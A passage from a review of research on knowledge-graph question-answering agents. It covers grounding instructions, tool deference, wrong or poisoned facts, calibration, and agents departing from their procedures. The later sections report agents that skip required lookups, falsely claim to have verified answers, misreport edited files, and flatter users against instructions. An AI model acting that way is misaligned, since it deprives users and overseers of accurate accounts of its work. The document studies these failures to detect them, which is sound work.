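Developers often try to stop a model from answering from memory by adding a grounding instruction, a sentence in the prompt telling the model to use only the facts supplied. Canedo tested this instruction with his six models and 125 Wikidata questions. As in his other experiments, the prompt already contained the facts, so the results may not apply to agents that search for facts themselves.

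One condition replaced the facts with a note that none were available but kept the grounding instruction. The models' F1 score was 0.035, or 0.019 with a reworded grounding instruction. When they were given no facts and asked to answer as best they could, they scored 0.299. Evidently, the models could answer many of the questions without the facts but did not do so when told to use only the supplied facts.

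The prompt with the grounding instruction also differed from the other by requiring the model to list the facts it had used, which is hard when there aren't any. This requirement may have discouraged answers too, so the instruction may not account for the full drop from 0.299 to 0.035.

This difference between the prompts explains the finding that Canedo retracted. He had compared models that received correct facts and the grounding instruction with models that received neither. The mistake is easy to make because an instruction to use the supplied facts seems pointless when there are none. The table gives F1 for all three conditions. The plain-prompt scores at one to three hops are calculated from the differences he reports.

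| Hops | Questions | No facts, plain prompt | No facts, grounding instruction | Correct facts, grounding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.17 | 0.014 | 0.823 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.31 | 0.046 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.39 | 0.044 | 0.311 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.061 | 0.208 |

The graph appears harmful at three and four hops when the plain prompt is compared with the last column, which was Canedo's original finding. When both conditions included the grounding instruction, the facts helped at one, two and three hops. At four hops the improvement was 0.147, but this was based on only 12 questions, seven of which showed no benefit, so it could easily be due to chance.

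Despite the retraction, graph facts may sometimes hurt performance. Canedo also tried a permissive prompt that supplied the facts and let the models add their own knowledge. At four hops the models scored 0.425 with this prompt, compared with 0.545 with the plain prompt and no facts. The prompts differed here too, and only four of the 12 questions had their answers in the supplied facts, so this is weak evidence of harm.

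Because the instruction was the same in both conditions, the comparison is also a good test of whether the models' answers depended on the facts. The models scored almost nothing without facts, so most of their score with facts must have depended on having them. They scored only 0.005 when Canedo supplied facts about something else, which suggests that the facts did not raise scores merely by encouraging the models to answer from memory.

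Canedo tested how much the grounding instruction lowers accuracy when the supplied facts are correct, but concluded that he couldn't measure the effect. His grounding prompt told the models to begin their answers with "Answer:", while the permissive prompt let them write freely. His scoring program looked for that label and, if it was missing, used a backup method to find the answer in the text.

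The permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher with the backup method on, but the grounding prompt scored 0.039 higher with it off. Both differences were statistically significant, although they came from the same responses. The backup method had rescued 76 answers, all from the permissive prompt.

More questions wouldn't solve this problem. Canedo says a fair test would need the same answer format for both prompts and a scoring program he had checked on each kind of response. It would also need to test the grounding instruction separately from the requirement to list evidence. Until someone runs that test, developers can't assume that the instruction is harmless, or that it does much harm, when retrieval works.

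### Written reasoning

A trace may also contain the model's thoughts, which often look like the missing explanation. For example, an agent may write "I have the director, now I need his place of birth" and then look up a birthplace. The text alone doesn't show that the thought led to the lookup, or that the lookup led to the answer.

Graph Explorer is the clearest case because its training examples had only a placeholder in the thought field, so what the trained agent writes there doesn't explain its choices. The agent still did well on CWQ, which shows that an agent can navigate without meaningful written reasoning. Readers could miss this because the paper's illustration of the Giza search has a sensible thought before each call. It isn't clear where those thoughts came from.

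Other agents learn to write thoughts that sound better but may be no more informative. GraphWalker was trained partly on explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the fact, so it learned to write plausible reasons whether or not they affect what it does next.

Agreement between an agent's thoughts and its calls isn't enough to show that its answer comes from the graph. The reward for Sun and Kazakov's one-call agent included a term for thoughts that matched the calls after them, but the agent still answered from memory. Such agreement can show that the model did what it said it would do next, but not whether it used the result.

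Asking a model to cite its evidence gives readers something more concrete to check, but has a similar weakness. Canedo's program could check whether a cited triple was among the supplied facts, but not whether the model had used it. When he made the models list their evidence before answering, the share of genuine citations rose by 2.8 percentage points, but F1 fell by 0.021. Telling the models to think step by step also lowered F1, by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions with two to four hops. These were small changes on one set of questions, but they give little reason to treat better-looking reasoning as a sign of better answers.

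Written thoughts may still influence an agent, since a ReAct agent reads its earlier thoughts before each step. The experiments described here didn't test this by editing or deleting thoughts during a search and checking whether the calls or the answer changed.

### What a trace can settle

A trace can still rule out some explanations. If the only tool result is a list of relations, as with the one-call agent, the answer can't have been copied from the graph. A reader can work this out from the tool results alone, without relying on the model's explanation of how it got the answer.

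A trace can also show that the graph supports an answer. If it contains the triples linking *Jaws* to Spielberg and Spielberg to Cincinnati, a reader can confirm that Cincinnati is the graph's answer, even if the model had already memorized it. That may be enough for someone checking whether this answer agrees with the graph, but not for someone deciding whether to trust the agent with a private graph or recently changed facts, where the model's memory will be missing or out of date.

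Traces are also useful for finding mistakes. For each attempt, Chen and colleagues counted how many hops on the reference route the agent had made. They divided the questions with four-hop routes into three groups of about 60, according to this overlap. The agent answered 37 per cent of questions correctly in the group with the least overlap and 80 per cent in the group with the most. Harder questions may have caused both the missed hops and the wrong answers, so this doesn't prove that the missed hops caused the wrong answers. They are still a sensible place for a developer to start looking, provided that someone has already worked out the correct route.

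## Accepting what the tool returns

An agent can also rely too much on a tool. A lookup may return a fact that is wrong, out of date or about a different entity, and some tools return predictions instead of stored facts. Some agents repeat a doubtful result without checking it against other evidence.

### Copying a classifier

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, measured how closely an agent follows a tool's predictions. Their main graph, ogbn-arxiv, contains about 169,000 scientific papers linked by citations, and the task is to assign a paper to one of 40 subjects. They trained a graph neural network to predict a paper's subject from the features of that paper and its neighbors in the graph, then gave the network as a tool to a ReAct agent based on Qwen2.5-7B.

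The agent could read the paper's title and abstract and make three kinds of call. One returned the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Another returned a warning score; according to the agent's instructions, a high score meant the classifier was more likely to be wrong. The third estimated the probability of a link to another paper.

Classification is easier when a paper's neighbours share its subject, a property called homophily. Wang and Vemuri therefore grouped the papers by the proportion of neighbours with the same subject and tested 50 from each group in each of five runs. They also tested the classifier alone, the model with only the text, and the model with a different tool that listed up to ten neighbours, along with their subjects if the training data included them.

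| Neighbours with the same subject | Agent with classifier | Classifier alone | Agent with neighbours' subjects | Model with text only | Agent's agreement with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 13% | 16% | 97.6% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 97.6% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 99.2% |

The agent gave the classifier's answer almost every time. For 83 per cent of papers, it read the prediction in a single call and did not request the warning score, although its budget allowed more calls.

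Agreement this high can be reasonable. The classifier was more accurate than the text-only model in every group, so an agent with no other information would usually do well to follow it. But an agent that always follows the classifier repeats all its errors.

Agreement with the classifier rose from 60 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 97 per cent for a 3-billion model and 98 per cent for a 7-billion model. A 0.5-billion model hardly managed to call the tool. Wang and Vemuri conclude that more capable models defer more. But the 1.5-billion model was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the classifier, so its disagreements were mostly errors, and the increase may just mean that larger models copy an answer more reliably.

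### What better choices could have gained

To estimate the cost of copying, Wang and Vemuri imagined an oracle that sees three answers to each question, from the agent with the classifier, the agent with the neighbours' subjects and the text-only model. If any of the three is right, the oracle picks it. The oracle gap is

oracle accuracy − accuracy of the agent with the classifier.

For papers with high homophily, the larger model's agent scored 0.71 and the oracle 0.93, a gap of 0.22. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was 0.12. The same classifier still limited the larger model's agent, while the alternatives had improved.

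No real system could match the oracle, because it uses the right answer to choose. It also benefits from lucky guesses, since it gets three chances at every paper. The gap also exaggerates the agent's own failure. Wang and Vemuri describe the neighbour tool as available but unused, but their protocol gave it to a separate agent, so part of the gap measures the value of a tool the agent didn't have.

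They also tried a gate, a simple rule outside the agent that chooses between the two tools. It uses the neighbour-based answer if the neighbours' known subjects mostly agree, and the classifier's answer otherwise. This raised accuracy from 71 to 83 per cent for papers with high homophily, but lowered it from 44 to 41 per cent in the middle group and from 29 to 18 per cent in the lowest. Overall accuracy fell from 48.1 to 47.5 per cent.

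The gate failed because it can check whether the neighbours agree with one another, but not whether the paper belongs with them. For example, a cryptography paper linked mainly to machine-learning papers has neighbours that agree on the wrong subject.

More elaborate rules also used the classifier's confidence and the number of links. The best reached 53.7 per cent, compared with 65.6 for the oracle, closing about a third of the gap. Wang and Vemuri suspect that the information needed to choose well isn't available when the agent answers. But none of their rules used the warning score, so it is unclear whether reading it would have helped the agent.

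The copying also appeared on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science, where agreement was between 96 and 100 per cent. But it was much weaker in other model families. Mistral-7B agreed with the classifier 53 per cent of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60 per cent. Both still scored lower than the classifier, at 32 and 36 per cent compared with its 49.

The instructions required every agent to gather evidence with its tools before answering, which partly explains why agents called the classifier. The instructions didn't require them to adopt its result. Wang and Vemuri tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so their results show that this failure can happen but provide little evidence of how common it is among current leading models.

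### Irrelevant facts and the wrong facts

Even an ordinary lookup, which makes no predictions, can return facts about the wrong entity. One of Canedo's Wikidata questions was where the poet Alexander Pope is buried. The software that collected the facts picked the wrong Alexander, so the models received triples about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond.

Canedo tested two versions of this problem. In one, the prompt always contained the answer path, and he replaced some or all of the other triples with triples from an unrelated question. Each prompt had 50 triples, an average of 23 of them on the answer path. Replacing all the others changed F1 by only +0.003 (95 per cent interval −0.019 to +0.031). On the 48 questions that the models couldn't answer without a graph, the change was +0.015, also indistinguishable from zero, so the models weren't just ignoring the facts and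 relying on memory.

This suggests that a search tool should return too much rather than risk leaving out the answer path. The test covered only four models, though, and about half of each prompt was still relevant. The irrelevant triples also came from a single other question, which may make them easier to ignore than a mixture from many sources. They did slightly reduce the share of genuine citations, from 91.4 to 88.8 per cent.

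In the other version, Canedo also removed the answer path, giving the models all the facts for a different question and letting them use their own knowledge as well. F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Most of that fall came from losing the right facts, since models given no facts at all scored 0.299. Adding the wrong facts accounted for the remaining 0.068.

Even that figure is uncertain, because the models with no facts had a differently worded prompt. Canedo treats 0.068 as a rough limit on the harm, but the wording could have made the harm look smaller as easily as larger. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5 scored higher with the wrong facts (0.387) than with none (0.334), as did GPT-5 Mini (0.356 versus 0.282). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with the wrong facts.

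The average is also misleading for anyone with a private graph. Despite the wrong facts, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph, but only 0.006 on the others. Nearly all the correct answers came from memory, and a model has no memory of a company's private data.

Canedo concludes that models don't detect a wrong set of facts. His scores don't quite establish this, because a false answer and a refusal both get an F1 of zero. He himself attributes the near-zero score under the grounding instruction to models declining to answer, which they should do when the facts are irrelevant to the question.

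These models received their facts in the prompt and never navigated the graph. An agent that retrieved facts about Jenson Button instead of Alexander Pope could search again, or it could follow more links from the wrong person. Canedo's experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Missing facts

A gap in the graph is harder to notice than an irrelevant fact because the tool returns nothing to question. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, studied how much depends on where the gap is. They used 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, the Wikidata set built with GPT-4.1, and removed up to 30 per cent of the triples supplied with each question. The agents could search only the triples that remained. All the systems in this table used Qwen2.5-7B:

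| System | F1 with all triples | Loss, random triples | Loss, triples near the topic entity | Loss, triples near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5% | 7.0 points | 3.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Plan-on-Graph | 79.9% | 6.8 points | 2.7 points | 11.6 points |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7% | 12.1 points | 2.3 points | 19.8 points |
| Model with the triples in its prompt | 85.3% | 11.1 points | 3.0 points | 21.3 points |

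Losing triples near the answer did the most damage to every system. Losing triples near the topic entity did little damage, which is more surprising because an agent normally has to start there. The agent may have found other routes or answered from memory. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the software could run out of triples of one kind before reaching its quota.

On the complete graph, the model did best when it read all the triples. When triples near the answer were missing, this method scored 64.0 per cent, behind Think-on-Graph at 68.1 and Plan-on-Graph at 68.3. The ranking of methods on a complete graph may therefore not hold on an incomplete one.

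Generate-on-Graph was designed for incomplete graphs and lets the model supply missing facts from memory, but it lost more than the other two agents. A 7-billion-parameter model may not have memorized enough facts for this to work. El Khatib and Difallah (2026) warn in *Explore-over-Graph* that facts generated this way may be invented. Their system instead predicts missing links from patterns in the rest of the graph, and they report that it outperformed comparable untrained methods on incomplete graphs with several language models.

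That avoids one source of invention, but a predicted link is still a guess. If the tool returns it in the same form as a stored fact, an agent that copies its tools' output has no reason to treat it differently. The tool should therefore label predicted links. As a further check, *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proposes testing whether a source passage supports each added triple. A true triple can fail this check, and a user then has no way to confirm it.

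### Falling back to the web

An agent can also look for a missing fact outside the graph. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Then Retrieve*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent called Graph-RFT to plan its search, query Freebase, and search the web when the graph has no answer. If a lookup finds nothing, the tool returns a message that the graph has no information and the agent should use the web tool. The agent then receives the top few results from Bing.

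The training reward includes a small penalty for searching the web when the graph is complete, and another for not searching the web when the graph is incomplete. These penalties are meant to stop the agent from skipping the graph. The researchers could apply them only because they had removed facts from the graphs themselves and so knew which graphs had gaps.

They tested the agent on the complete graph and again after removing 40 per cent of the key triples for each question:

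| Question set | Complete graph | Incomplete graph, with web search | Incomplete graph, without web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 80.7% | 67.2% | 62.6% |
| WebQSP | 90.6% | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| GrailQA | 84.6% | 73.3% | 69.1% |
| SimpleQuestions | 76.9% | 62.4% | 57.3% |

Web search added 2.9 to 5.1 points, much less than the missing triples would have added. On CWQ, planning helped more than web search did. Without planning, the agent scored 55.3 per cent on the incomplete graph, even with web search.

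Song and colleagues say that their agent remains stable when facts are missing. It scores higher than earlier systems, but its scores drop by about as much as theirs. On CWQ its score fell by 13.5 points, compared with 14.8 for Generate-on-Graph with GPT-4. On WebQSP it fell by 4.3 points, compared with 4.1 for Generate-on-Graph.

The message from the tool solves the problem of the silent empty list and, unlike the error messages that Sun and Kazakov tried, gives the agent somewhere else to look. But it appears only when a lookup finds nothing, so a lookup that returns a wrong fact triggers no message. The agent is also allowed to search the web when a result seems implausible, but the experiments didn't test this because they removed facts without altering any.

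### Outdated and altered facts

A model's memory is a poor safeguard against an outdated graph, because the memory may be outdated too. In an example from *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat is asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 and names Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. If an old graph also listed Tuchel, its agreement with the model's memory would seem to confirm the wrong answer. A date on each fact would be more useful, if the tool returns it and the agent uses it.

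People can also alter a graph on purpose. Canedo's wrong facts don't measure this risk, because they were about unrelated subjects and mostly offered no plausible answer. A deliberate change, such as a false birthplace for Steven Spielberg, would fit the question. Canedo cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which deliberately false triples cut the F1 of RoG, the trained system that proposes chains of relations, from 70 to 38 per cent. He recommends guarding how facts are added to a graph as carefully as developers guard the text in a prompt. That seems right, since a false triple looks like any other and affects every later search that uses it.

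### Declining to answer

When the evidence is missing or doubtful, an agent can abstain, for example by responding that it couldn't find the answer. Language models are often bad at this even without a graph. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length fail on unanswerable questions, where they should express uncertainty or point out the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs in such models that a question couldn't be solved, although their answers often left this out.

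Telling a model it may abstain can help. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) found that combining this permission with step-by-step reasoning improved both abstention and accuracy, but smaller models benefited less. This is discouraging for graph agents, since many use small models. Abstaining too often also hurts performance, as GPT-4o's low score in Sun and Kazakov's test suggests.

Another option is to have the system attach a confidence to each answer and withhold the answers with the lowest confidence. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts *n* answers into groups by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence in each group *B*ₘ:

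ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |accuracy(*B*ₘ) − confidence(*B*ₘ)|

A system that is 90 per cent confident in every answer and right half the time has an error of 0.40.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, found errors of this size when GPT-3.5 answered from retrieved graph facts. On one-hop questions from MetaQA, a set of film questions, the calibration error was 0.433. Their method, Ca2KG, reduced it to 0.067 as follows:

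1. The model answers from the retrieved facts.
2. A second prompt tells it to assume that its answer was wrong because the facts were poor, and to answer again.
3. A third prompt tells it to assume that it used the facts badly, and to answer again.
4. The model merges answers that mean the same thing and gives each one a probability equal to its share of the three.

Ren and colleagues describe this as causal inference, and their formula penalises an answer whose probability varies between the prompts. But step 4 assigns the same probabilities to all three prompts, so if the model follows its instructions, the penalty is always zero and the method is just a vote among three answers.

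Much of the improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 55.4 to 87.6 per cent. A system that is nearly always certain becomes better calibrated by being right more often. A fairer comparison is with a version of Ca2KG without the two follow-up prompts. That version was already 86.5 per cent accurate, and the prompts roughly halved its calibration error of 0.134. They also made withholding answers more effective, raising accuracy averaged over different levels of withholding from 0.894 to 0.947.

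The method did less well on WebQSP, where the error on one-hop questions was still 0.196. Ren and colleagues tested only two old models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3. Many of the reference answers in both question sets are also wrong, which affects any measure of calibration.

A vote can reveal a model's uncertainty about how to interpret the facts, but it is much less likely to reveal errors in the facts themselves. If the graph wrongly lists Cleveland as Spielberg's birthplace, the model may well answer "Cleveland" to all three prompts, and the system will report complete confidence.

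## Departing from the specified procedure

An agent departs from its specified procedure when its behaviour conflicts with a requirement in its instructions or in the code around it. Some agents leave out required steps or take steps their instructions rule out. Wang and Vemuri's agent copied a classifier's predictions, but it did make the lookup its instructions required.

Whether a behaviour counts as a departure depends on the system's specified procedure. Think-on-Graph allows the model to answer from memory, but an agent told to ground its answers in the graph departs from its procedure if it does the same, even when the answer is correct. Accuracy scores therefore often miss these departures.

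### Why an agent might depart

Suppose the instructions for the graph of six facts require a lookup for every hop. An agent looks up who directed *Jaws*, skips the lookup for Spielberg's birthplace and answers "Cincinnati". The skipped lookup has at least four possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

The agent may have been unable to comply, perhaps because "place of birth" fell outside the part of the list it could see or because it had no calls left. A developer could test this by showing the agent that relation or giving it more calls.

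Training may have rewarded the shortcut. If every right answer received the full reward, a model that already knew the birthplace got no extra reward for doing the second lookup. Comparing the agent before and after training would help test this.

The instruction may have allowed the departure. "Use the graph when you need to", for example, doesn't clearly require a lookup for a fact the model can recall. If the agent complies when the instruction is changed to "make one lookup for every hop", the original wording probably caused the departure.

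An agent may also depart from the procedure even though the instruction was clear and it could comply. Researchers can conclude this only by ruling out other explanations, and the conclusion doesn't establish a motive. The agent may have fallen back on a habit from training.

### Finding departures in a log

On graphs, departures fall into roughly six classes:

| Departure | Example on the *Jaws* question | Sign in the log |
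|---|---|---|
| Skipped lookup | The agent answers "Cincinnati" without making a call | A required call is missing |
| Token lookup | It lists the relations of *Jaws*, then answers "Cincinnati" | The call is there, but its result contains neither the answer nor a fact leading to it |
| Stopping early | It finds Spielberg and submits his name | A required step is unfinished, although the budget isn't |
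| Never submitting | It finds Cincinnati but keeps searching | The run ends without a submission |
| Invented identifier | It tries to follow a relation called "birth city" | The name appears in a call but nowhere in the prompt before it |
| False claim of a check | It makes one lookup and writes that it confirmed the birthplace twice | No second call matches the claim |

A program can find skipped lookups and missing submissions by counting calls. To find invented identifiers, it also needs the exact prompt the model received before each call. If the log stores only the full tool results, the program could wrongly conclude that the model saw a relation that was hidden from it.

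The log should also record why a run ended. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), which tests agents on long series of tasks, lists "failure to commit", where an agent performs several operations but never submits an answer, as a common outcome. It has a separate count for runs that overflow the model's context window. The distinction is useful because an agent whose prompt has overflowed may be unable to submit anything.

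Perfunctory lookups and false claims of having checked take more interpretation to identify. A list of relations might help a model recall the answer without containing it, and "I checked this" might mean that the model reread an earlier result. An instruction that defines a check as a separate call removes much of this ambiguity.

### What graph studies have tested

There is little direct evidence of how graph agents depart from instructions. Sun and Kazakov recorded token lookups, but in small models they had trained themselves. Chen and colleagues counted unseen identifiers and missing submissions in agents built on a single 8-billion-parameter model. Jha and colleagues put a search procedure into an agent's prompt, but they scored the faults the agent found, not the steps it followed. Canedo's grounding instruction had a large effect, but his models did not have to search.

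A better test would give one agent several procedures on the same graph and measure how closely it followed each. Researchers have run a similar test on programming agents. Their results may not carry over to graphs, where the tools are simpler and a failed call often returns nothing, but they show what such a test can reveal.

### Programming agents with eight plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, gave programming agents real software faults to fix. (This is a different Liu from the one cited for Compositional Chain-of-Relations.) The standard plan told each agent to navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. In other settings, they removed the plan, removed or added phases, changed the order, or repeated the standard plan every five steps. They collected 21,120 runs across four models and eight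 settings.

They scored each run on three measures. Coverage, *C*, is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order, *O*, is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity, *F*, falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. It is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that appear in the plan, the run or both. Overall compliance is

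(*C* × *O* × *F*)^(1/3).

An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits has completed two of the four phases, in the right order, and added nothing. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives an overall score of about 0.63.

The same formula would work for a graph agent whose plan was to list an entity's relations, follow one, check the result and submit. But the formula counts a phase as soon as it appears, so an agent could get a perfect score by making one perfunctory call for each phase.

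The table gives average compliance under four of the plans. In each cell, the first figure is for runs that fixed the fault and the second is for runs that didn't.

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, repeated every five steps | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Patch before reproducing the fault | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
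| Run existing tests at the start and end | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Write a summary before submitting | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored low on its failed runs, in many cases probably because it couldn't operate the tools rather than because it disobeyed instructions. With the summary phase added, it had tool-calling failures on 413 of the 497 main tasks. A run that ends early because of such errors can't include the later phases.

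Devstral-small has the highest scores, but it may comply more out of habit than because of the plan. It mostly followed the standard sequence even without a plan, and when the plan told it to patch the code before reproducing the fault, it still tended to reproduce the fault first. The instruction was clear and the model could do both steps, so this may well be a case where an agent could have complied but did something else. A test has to change the instructions to distinguish compliance from habit.

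Adding a sensible step could make an agent worse. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks when its plan began with running the software's existing tests. Liu and colleagues think the long test output drew it into fixing the test environment instead of the bug. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which often ran existing tests anyway, did only slightly worse. Adding a summary step at the end also made little difference, except to DeepSeek-R1. An added step seems most likely to hurt when it comes early and the model wouldn't normally take it.

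Following the standard plan could also hurt performance. All four models solved fewer tasks overall without it, but each solved between 11 and 34 that it had failed with it. Much of this was chance, since the range was only 4 to 16 among tasks that the model had failed in all three standard runs. In the cases the researchers inspected, the model had often written a faulty test to reproduce the problem, then repeatedly changed its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have remembered the solution from training.

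A graph agent could face a similar problem if its instructions required it to confirm every answer with a second fact. In a graph that stores only one fact about Spielberg's birthplace, the agent would have to search forever, reject the right answer or break the rule.

Repeating the plan every five steps improved all four models' success and DeepSeek-V3's compliance. This suggests that some departures occur because the original instructions lose influence as the prompt grows. On 31 tasks from a harder set, compliance was 13 per cent lower on average, so results from easy tasks may be too optimistic. None of the four is a current leading model.

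### Abandoned plans and rules about manner

An agent can also abandon a plan it wrote itself. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, studied 117 traces from a web-research agent in which other researchers had already marked the errors. Annotators linked 126 of the 570 errors to a failure to follow the agent's plan. Of these, 74 per cent were marked as high-impact, compared with 47 per cent of all the errors. These figures are shares of known errors, so they don't measure how often the agent abandoned its plans.

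In one trace, the agent planned to use its search tool to verify a statistic about women in computer science. Instead, it wrote that it recalled the figures. It then used them to calculate an answer of 30 years, which it submitted. The trace contains both the plan and the stated recollection, so a reader can identify the skipped search without knowing the right answer.

Reading every trace by hand takes a long time, so Jia and colleagues had a language model look for departures. On the test traces, it found 89 per cent of the plan-following errors that people had marked, but people had marked only 52 per cent of the errors it flagged. Some of the others were real errors that the annotators had missed. A judge like this is useful for choosing which traces a person should read, but its count of departures would be unreliable.

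Whether an agent follows an instruction may also depend on how easy the instruction is to check. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper for a 2027 conference, compared a GPT-4o chat agent's behaviour with its instructions. The agent helped people reflect on their careers, and the researchers analysed all 17,930 turns of its conversations across two studies. These are the results from the second study:

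| Instruction | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | 72% of replies complied |
| End each activity with the scripted wording | 98% of sessions included it |
| Don't be overly agreeable or automatically validate everything | 51.7% of its turns contained praise, approval or reassurance |
| Ask gently challenging follow-up questions | 1.2% of its turns contained a challenge |

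The agent mostly followed the rules that a program could check, but mostly did not follow the rules about manner. The rate of challenges was about 1 per cent in both studies, even though only the second study's prompt asked for them, so the instruction seems to have had almost no effect. This comparison is less certain because different people took part in the two studies.

Rules that are easy to check also tend to be precise, whereas "overly agreeable" leaves room for interpretation. Even the researchers' human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge. Training that favours pleasing replies could also explain the results, so they don't show that the agent behaved well because someone could grade it.

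For a graph agent, "verify your answer carefully" is closer to a rule about how to work than about what to do. "Before submitting, make a lookup that returns the entity in your answer" is easier to check and leaves less room for interpretation. An agent could still make the lookup without using the result, but a program could detect when it skipped the lookup.

Users often report agents departing from plans, but these reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts, many of them from programming communities, and identified 6,623 descriptions of failures. The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0 per cent of these, departed from an expected or approved plan in 11.5 per cent, and gave a false account of its actions in 10.3 per cent. One agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later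 found that one of them hadn't changed.

Nobody knows how many successful runs these users had, and people are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a routine one. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and ranked failures by how many participants had experienced them. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.03 with the ranking by how often the failures appeared on Reddit. The participants also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so it makes sense to look for departures in logs instead of waiting for complaints.

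### Enforcing the procedure

Developers can advise the model to follow a procedure or have software enforce parts of it:

| Method | What it guarantees | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firmer wording | Nothing | A longer prompt and possibly more refusals |
| Required calls fixed in code | The calls happen | Unnecessary calls and less freedom to adapt |
| Rejecting answers without a lookup | The agent makes at least one call before an answer gets through | Retries and an incentive for token lookups |
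| Restricting the text to paths in the graph | Every path the model writes exists in the graph | Control over how the model generates text, and an index of paths |
| Procedural Graphs | Nothing, because the model can ignore the advice | Extra model calls and the work of building the procedure |

Firmer wording is the easiest change to try, and it can work. Canedo's models answered far fewer questions from memory when given a grounding instruction. But firmer wording can also fail almost completely, as the career agent's response to "gently challenging" shows. Developers have to compare logs from before and after the change to see whether it worked.

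Hard-coding the calls is more reliable. For the *Jaws* question, software could list the film's relations and give them to the model, so the model couldn't skip that step. Think-on-Graph and EoG both hard-code much of the search this way. But the code can't make the model use the result, and a procedure that suits questions about directors may waste calls on questions about release dates.

A system can reject answers that the model gives without any lookup and still let the model choose its route. The simplest version counts lookup calls and returns the answer to the model if there were none. As with finish-or-fail scoring, the model can satisfy this check with a single perfunctory lookup.

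A stricter version rejects any answer that doesn't appear in a tool result. This would stop an agent from answering "Cincinnati" after listing only the relations of *Jaws*, but would still accept "Steven Spielberg", because a lookup had returned his name. It would also reject correct answers that the agent had to calculate, such as a count, or that the graph stored under another name. Either version needs a limit on retries and a way for the agent to report that it found nothing. Otherwise, a missing fact could keep the agent retrying indefinitely.

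Graph-constrained Reasoning, a method from 2024, restricts the text that the model can produce. A language model writes one token at a time by giving each possible token *w* a probability *p*(*w*). Restricted decoding sets *v*(*w*) to 1 if the token would continue a path in the graph and to 0 otherwise, then uses the probabilities

*p*′(*w*) = *p*(*w*)*v*(*w*) / Σ *p*(*w*′)*v*(*w*′),

where the sum covers every possible token *w*′. After "*Jaws*, directed by", the only permitted continuation on the graph of six facts would be "Steven Spielberg", so the model couldn't invent another director.

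A valid path can still lead to the wrong answer. If asked where Spielberg was born, the model could follow "date of birth" to 18 December 1946, using only links that exist in the graph. If the graph had no birthplace for him, the software would block "place of birth" and push the model towards the remaining relations, so it would also need to permit "no answer". The guarantee that the path is valid doesn't cover the final answer if the model can write that answer freely after reading the path.

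The index of permitted paths can also become very large. If each entity has 100 links, there are a million three-hop paths from one starting point. Software can instead look up the permitted links as the model writes, but this still requires control over the model's token probabilities, which a commercial service may not offer.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, take a less restrictive approach, in which the agent receives advice but can still choose a different action. Their graphs store steps in a procedure instead of facts about the world. A link might connect "check the answer" to "submit", with notes on when to make the move, how to make it and what to avoid. At each turn, software matches the agent's last action to a step in the graph and retrieves the steps up to two links ahead. A language model turns these steps into advice, which the software adds to the agent's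 prompt.

This method scored highest or tied for first in 21 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On HotpotQA, the closest of these tests to multi-hop graph questions, it scored between 0.9 points below and 1.3 points above the best alternative, so the benefit there was small at best. Agents given the guidance also used more tokens than agents without a procedural graph, by 33.4 per cent on a set of professional tasks and 55.4 per cent on simulated household tasks, although they took fewer steps on both.

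The specified procedure can itself cause failures. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions throughout a conversation, an expert's hand-written graph reduced success from 87.50 to 58.93 per cent. Lu and colleagues then had a language model revise the graph repeatedly, keeping only changes that didn't lower the score on separate validation tasks, and success rose to 92.86 per cent. A single revision without this check lowered success from 58.93 to 53.57 per cent.

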